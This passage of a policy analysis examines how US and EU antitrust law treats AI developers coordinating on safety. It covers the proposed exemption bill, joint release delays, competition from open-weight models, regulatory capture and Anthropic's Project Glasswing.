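| What it protects when companies plan a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| When the government can defeat the exemption | When either agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are acting unreasonably against competition | When the companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General proves that overall risk will probably rise |
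| Ban on price-fixing and market allocation | Information-sharing provision only | Information-sharing provision only |

Under Latta's wording, a customer could argue that the developers' conversations were lawful but the delay they agreed on was not. S. 5105 closes that gap. Latta also gave the agencies much more power, because either one could remove the exemption by making a determination, without first convincing a judge. A developer could begin a pause in good faith, lose its protection when a new FTC chairman took a different view, and face triple damages. S. 5105 is safer for developers in this respect, but it leaves out the FTC.

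Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July, under which notice would go only to the Attorney General. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the sponsors introduced their separate bill the next day, perhaps because they did not want to depend on the defence bill.

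*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though the word "sought" in the headline suggests that it was no longer secure. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and its announcement does not mention AI. No exemption had become law by then, so developers should plan as if they have none.

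### Three agreements under present law and the bill

#### An incident report

If OpenAI had told other developers in May 2026 about the notes its agents were leaving for one another, a court reviewing the exchange would almost certainly have applied the rule of reason. It would have had little basis to object, because the information helps each developer fix its own systems and does not stop anyone from competing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of companies that share information about cyber threats. Adding the model's planned release date or the cost of the test would have been riskier, since rivals could use those details to coordinate.

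S. 5105 would protect the exchange without requiring notice to the government. OpenAI would still have to leave out the costs, and the recipients would need their internal controls. The change would be modest but useful, because a lawyer could approve a standard form once and let researchers send reports the same day.

#### A common pre-release test

If five developers adopted the sample clause, with its 30-day wait and its limit on scores, their agreement on the questions and the scoring would be ordinary standard-setting. The wait and the limit carry more legal risk, because the developers would be promising one another not to sell a product. A court might still apply the rule of reason if an independent body set the limit, published its reasons and let each developer decide how to pass. The court would be more suspicious if the five had chosen a limit that their own current models met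 and a newcomer's did not.

Under the bill, developers in this agreement could share test questions and results without notice, but they would have to notify the Justice Department about the wait and the limit. They would also have to test only for covered risks. If they added a test for harmful manipulation, the exemption would probably not protect any limit based on it.

#### A 60-day joint delay

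The same five developers find that their newest models can break into widely used software. They agree not to release any such model for 60 days so that software companies can fix the flaws. Under current law, this agreement carries the most legal risk of the three, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and refuse to consider the flaws as a justification.

If the delay kept the price of a subscription $2 a month higher for 50 million customers, they would lose $200 million over two months and could claim three times that, $600 million, in damages. A court could make any one of the five developers pay the whole sum.

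Under S. 5105, the developers could send a notice and begin the delay the same day. If a customer sued, they would have to prove their purpose, and an email from a finance director welcoming the old model's continued strong sales would hurt their case. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction by showing that the delay did more harm than good, perhaps because it kept a useful tool from defenders while a foreign rival caught up. If the developers kept extending the delay after the flaws were fixed, their claim to an exclusive purpose would weaken, but someone would still have to go to court to end the delay.

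### Whether developers need an exemption

The best argument for reform is that uncertainty about antitrust law prevents lawful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane, gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign developers had used distillation to help cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Companies may need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use to detect distillation, but Meserole said the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

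Schnabel and Crane also note that several companies might want to give the government more than the 30 days' access to unreleased models that a recent executive order requests. Each would hesitate to act alone, but an agreement to act together could look like a limit on output. They argue that guidance would help but not be enough, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Companies had the same worry about working together on cyber threats in 2014, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance. Schnabel and Crane are not neutral about S. 5105, since they had proposed similar legislation and their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised its sponsors.

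The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, makes a related point about evidence, that the harm lies mostly in collaborations that never happen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only released ones. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies may also have been reluctant to show a rival an unreleased product. Most of the evidence of a chilling effect comes from developers, their trade body and lawyers who want to change the law. Some of them know directly what company lawyers advise, but outsiders cannot easily check how much of the caution comes from the law and how much from ordinary rivalry.

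OpenAI has weakened the case for an exemption, since Altman and Lehane have said that the company can work on safety without one. Their claim is probably right for research, testing and warnings about attacks, but it is much less convincing for a binding joint delay.

Other critics distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and suggest a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development. The two requests can be consistent, since a developer might want a temporary exemption until the regulation arrives. But a developer that obtained the exemption first would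 have less reason to support the regulation. Ferguson does not oppose guidance in general, as he dissented when the FTC withdrew its old guidelines in 2024.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means building barriers that protect a company from competitors. S. 5105 is narrower than the companies' request, but its provision on delays would still permit much of what the administration objects to.

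Most antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts from across the political spectrum whether safety cooperation among AI developers needs special protection. Most opposed a statutory exemption, and few if any of the published answers endorsed a bespoke law. Many wanted guidance or faster business review letters. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned against letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because companies would soon ask them to weigh every other social goal as well. A third thought direct regulation of AI would be the better policy.

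The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for incident reports and common tests, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance can do much less for a joint delay, because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot overrule *Professional Engineers* or stop a customer's lawsuit. If Congress wants developers to be able to delay together, it has to order or permit the delay.

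An order is better when there is time to write one, because it also binds a developer that does not want to take part. Permission could still be useful in an emergency, and a few changes would make S. 5105 harder to abuse. Congress could end each delay after 60 days unless the Justice Department agrees to renew it, require that the notice also go to the FTC, and require the companies to publish a short summary once it is safe.

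### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. It applies to foreign companies whose agreements take effect in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

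Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave some competition. These conditions leave slightly more room for public benefits than American law does. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment. AI developers could similarly argue that a short delay, tied to a known flaw, protects the public from harm that buyers would not have taken into account.

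The Commission has been much harsher when companies held back an improvement. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Developers planning a joint pause would therefore need evidence that each week of delay reduced a particular danger. They could also ask the Commission about their plan before they begin, since it can give informal guidance on novel questions.

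## Dealing with developers left outside

Even a lawful agreement binds only the developers that join it. Outsiders can win customers who don't want to wait for members' models, much as Chinese producers took business from the vitamin B6 cartel. Members can also use the standard to keep out rivals that pose no special danger. A regime has to prevent both problems, but these goals can conflict because the simplest way to stop an outsider from undercutting a standard is to keep its products off the market.

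### How outsiders gain

If ten firms each sell 100 tonnes of a chemical at a profit of $10 a tonne, each earns $1,000. If nine of them agree to sell only 80 tonnes each, and the shortage raises the profit to $15 a tonne, each of the nine earns $1,200. The tenth firm, which still sells 100 tonnes, earns $1,500 and could earn more by expanding. Every member would rather be the outsider, whose gains grow as the members cut their sales further.

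If the members of a safety agreement wait 30 days before each release, customers in a hurry have a reason to go to an AI developer outside it. That developer also saves the cost of the safety tests that members run. If it publishes its model's weights, customers can run the model themselves, so it doesn't need data centres to serve them.

Open-weight models also weaken the standard, whatever their market share. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So once an open-weight developer reproduces a dangerous capability that members have restricted, it becomes available to everyone. How long that takes depends on how far the outsiders are behind the members.

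### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger. If members delayed their releases, the measured gap would shrink even if their private lead stayed the same.

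The gap also depends on the task. On a test of computer work done through typed commands, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 88.3 and a leading OpenAI model scored 88.8, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But in July, when the British and American testing institutes assessed K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). One of the benchmarks, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and tests whether it can build a complete attack.

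For a safety standard, the gap in cyber capabilities matters more than the gap in general capabilities. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind on cyberattack tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. A 60-day joint delay to repair software flaws would be well within that gap, but a year-long delay would exceed it.

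### How widely American companies use them

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for two companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how common such use is.

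Other measures show the same pattern, though each has a bias. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. These figures come from Mozilla, which promotes open models, and they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's survey found that 79% of software developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but that projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

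Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. Customers of a developer that slowed down could therefore switch to these models.

### How long the lead would last

How long members can slow down before outsiders catch up depends on the members' lead and how fast outsiders close it. For example, outsiders might start six months behind and advance at the same speed as members. If members then agree to slow to 70% of that speed while outsiders keep theirs, the gap shrinks by 0.3 months each month, and outsiders catch up after 6 / 0.3 = 20 months.

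Outsiders that learn by copying would take longer. If half of their progress comes from training on the answers of members' models, that half slows when members do. Their overall pace falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, the gap shrinks by only 0.15 months each month, and the lead lasts 40 months. In general:

> months until outsiders catch up = lead / [(1 − members' pace) × (1 − share copied)]

| Starting lead | Nothing copied | Half copied | 80% copied |
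|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months | 50 months |
| 6 months | 20 months | 40 months | 100 months |

If outsiders could only copy, they would never catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, slowing down would shrink the American lead less than critics fear. But nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of China's progress depends on this extraction, and the benefit would be delayed because outsiders could keep copying the models already on sale.

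The assumption that outsiders were no faster to begin with may also be wrong. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months even if nobody slowed down, and in about six if closed developers slowed to 70% of their current pace. Mozilla describes its method as simplified, and AISI's finding that the gap in cyber capabilities has held since July gives some reason to doubt that open models are gaining so quickly.

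Members would probably abandon the agreement well before their lead reached zero. In the basic example, half the lead is gone after ten months. A pacing agreement should therefore require someone other than the members to measure the lead regularly, and specify what happens if it falls below a set level.

### Remedies against undercutting

**Purchasing bans.** The two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, so companies could probably comply with a ban if they had notice. Enforcing it would be harder,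 because a company can download a model without paying or telling anyone.

A ban based on nationality also gives Chinese developers no reason to be careful. Some already do more on safety than others. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the year to June 2026. Federal buyers could instead accept any model that passes the standard's tests, wherever it comes from. A standards body can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. It could not tell how carefully the developer had trained the model, but a developer that wanted federal customers would have a reason to show how careful it had been.

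**Conditions on cloud access.** Cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse those that ignore the standard, much as banks screen customers to prevent money laundering. Ansari explains that this works best for training, because a few identifiable customers book many chips for a long time. Checking how people use finished models means monitoring huge numbers of small, automated requests, which raises more serious privacy problems. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids the checks.

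Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop models, so each could end up deciding whether a rival may train its own. A regulator or standards body should set the conditions for renting chips, and the cloud companies should only apply them.

**Chip export controls.** In the example above, the lead would last 40 months instead of 20 if controls held outsiders to 85% of their former speed. The real effect is uncertain. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, though the rules have changed several times. Open-weight models still narrowed the cyber gap in 2025 and 2026, but they might have narrowed it faster without the restrictions. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed about China and open models all year. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with developers that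 want them. Export controls slow careful and careless developers alike, and they have no effect on weights that are already public.

Preventing outsiders from copying members' work might do more. If outsiders owe half of their progress to copying and members could halve the amount copied, outsiders' pace would fall to about 68%, slightly slower than the members'. This assumes that members could detect the copying and that outsiders could not replace the lost material with their own research.

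**Agreements between states.** No American standard can bind a developer in China unless the Chinese government agrees. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) pointed out that countries, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman has proposed a forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The forum would use access to models and markets as leverage. That leverage weakens as open-weight models improve, since a country can download them.

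But governments also face some of the same dangers. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes a letter in which American state attorneys general write that at least one Chinese developer has reported an incident like the July break-in. A first agreement could cover incident reports and tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, done before any developer publishes weights. Criminals could use a dangerous open-weight model against the United States or China, so both would gain from such tests even while competing over everything else.

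### When compliance costs favour large companies

All of these measures except the last can also exclude a legitimate rival. A purchasing rule that requires a certificate protects the public only if a competent newcomer can get one. Otherwise, it works like the bus station in the earlier example, which turned away any coach company that hadn't passed its competitors' inspection.

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. If meeting the standard costs $20 million a year in security, tests and lawyers, that is 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion and 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, contrasts a 40-person start-up with companies that have thousands of engineers, and finds no provisions in the White House Accord or current legislative drafts that scale with a company's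 size. But California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

The burden looks smaller next to the cost of building a frontier model. The training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, so $20 million for compliance would add about a seventh. A company with the money for that run could probably afford the tests too. The standard would do more harm if it imposed the same cost on companies whose models were far from the frontier.

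The 30-day waiting period is a separate problem because an established developer can keep selling its old model in the meantime, while a newcomer with only one model has to pay its staff without any revenue. A standards body could reduce this disadvantage by giving first-time applicants priority for testing and paying part of their audit fees from a common fund.

### Charges of regulatory capture

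Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The Next Web reports that critics worry a heavy certification process would require lawyers, security teams and political contacts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have, but that start-ups and open-source developers lack. According to Mills, those three companies plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, and critics fear it will leave out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

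Gomez calls the leading developers' plans "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but warns that AI could repeat the history of credit rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status but never published criteria for how others could earn it, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave their top rating to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Gomez also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for carmakers. They had lobbied for it by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and serviced them.

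The history of the credit rating agencies is a good argument against unpublished entry criteria. It is weaker evidence that more competition would have helped, because agencies paid by issuers might have competed by giving lenient ratings.

Twenty-six attorneys general from states and territories, including at least one Republican, wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026. They thought developers might be able to prevent the harms themselves, but "their incentives make it unlikely" that they would act quickly or effectively enough. Connecticut Daily Intel reports that the attorneys general also asked for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists other demands, including safety leaders "unburdened by profit maximization" and no federal override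 of state laws. The attorneys general therefore see no conflict between wanting stricter rules and wanting more protection for competition.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but describes his September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so that only its competitors would face new costs. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they hinder it, and he doubts that outside monitoring can work unless the government enforces it.

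Karpf expects embedded evaluators either to leave for jobs at the developers they evaluate or to be hopelessly outmatched. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one, and may avoid offending a future employer in the meantime. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer would help, but only if evaluators earned enough to accept them.

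In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for well-considered regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. His November principles address some of the criticism more directly. Parekh reports that they would leave states free to go further in most areas, let people sue developers that had complied with the rules, and define a process for government decisions to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. According to The Next Web, the chiefs of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that they want to regulate only the small class of most powerful models.

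These replies make the charge less convincing against Amodei's latest plan than against the weaker bill that Anthropic circulated in October. They do not settle whether the companies are sincere, but a regime should not depend on their sincerity. Even a sincere company can write rules that suit it, because it naturally thinks its own methods are the sensible ones.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing already shows how a safety measure can exclude rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because attackers might use it against critical infrastructure. It instead formed Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies that could use the model only to find and fix security flaws. Members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike.

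Madhavi Singh warns that the group could break American antitrust law. Google can fix its browser before smaller browser makers have seen the tool, and CrowdStrike gains an advantage over security companies that Anthropic did not invite. Members also share technical information and best practices, which might lead them to behave alike in other ways. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are not in the group, and it is unclear how Anthropic decided which companies run critical infrastructure. Singh adds that AI companies have exaggerated danger before. OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow.

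Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, and many outsiders benefit when Google or Apple fixes a flaw in software they use. But the danger to excluded companies has grown. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so a company that never had access to Mythos may now face attackers with a similar tool. This supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start, and makes it more important to give other defenders access quickly.

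Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which could limit what members share, how they use the model and how long the exclusive access lasts. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the longer term, the planned centre for sharing threat information, which the Department of Homeland Security would supervise, could reduce the need for private groups.

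### Five tests for any proposal

A reader can check a proposed standard for signs of capture without having to judge anyone's motives.

1. **Open membership.** Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join, at a fee it can afford, and appeal to someone other than the members if they refuse. The three rating agencies kept their position for decades because no such conditions existed.
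2. **Size thresholds.** The most expensive duties should fall only on developers at or near the frontier. The threshold should depend mainly on what a model can do, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Cheap duties, such as reporting a break-in, can apply to everyone.
3. **Published decisions.** The body should publish its limits, its verdicts and its reasons, including when it refuses a newcomer or excuses a member. It can withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for a fixed period. Without published reasons, nobody can tell whether two developers with the same scores received the same treatment.
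4. **Outside votes.** People with no job, shares or contracts at a member company should hold a majority. They should include some who understand open-weight models and smaller businesses, because a board of retired executives from the largest developers could pass the test on paper.
5. **An expiry date.** Restrictions and special privileges should end on a stated date unless someone other than the members renews them. The renewal should require fresh evidence that the danger still exists.

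The Schiff–Banks bill does poorly on these tests. It would protect companies that agree on a delay without requiring them to admit anyone else. It would also keep their notices confidential, give outsiders no vote and set no maximum length for the delay. Project Glasswing would do better if Anthropic published its entry criteria and a date for wider access, even if it kept the model from the general public.
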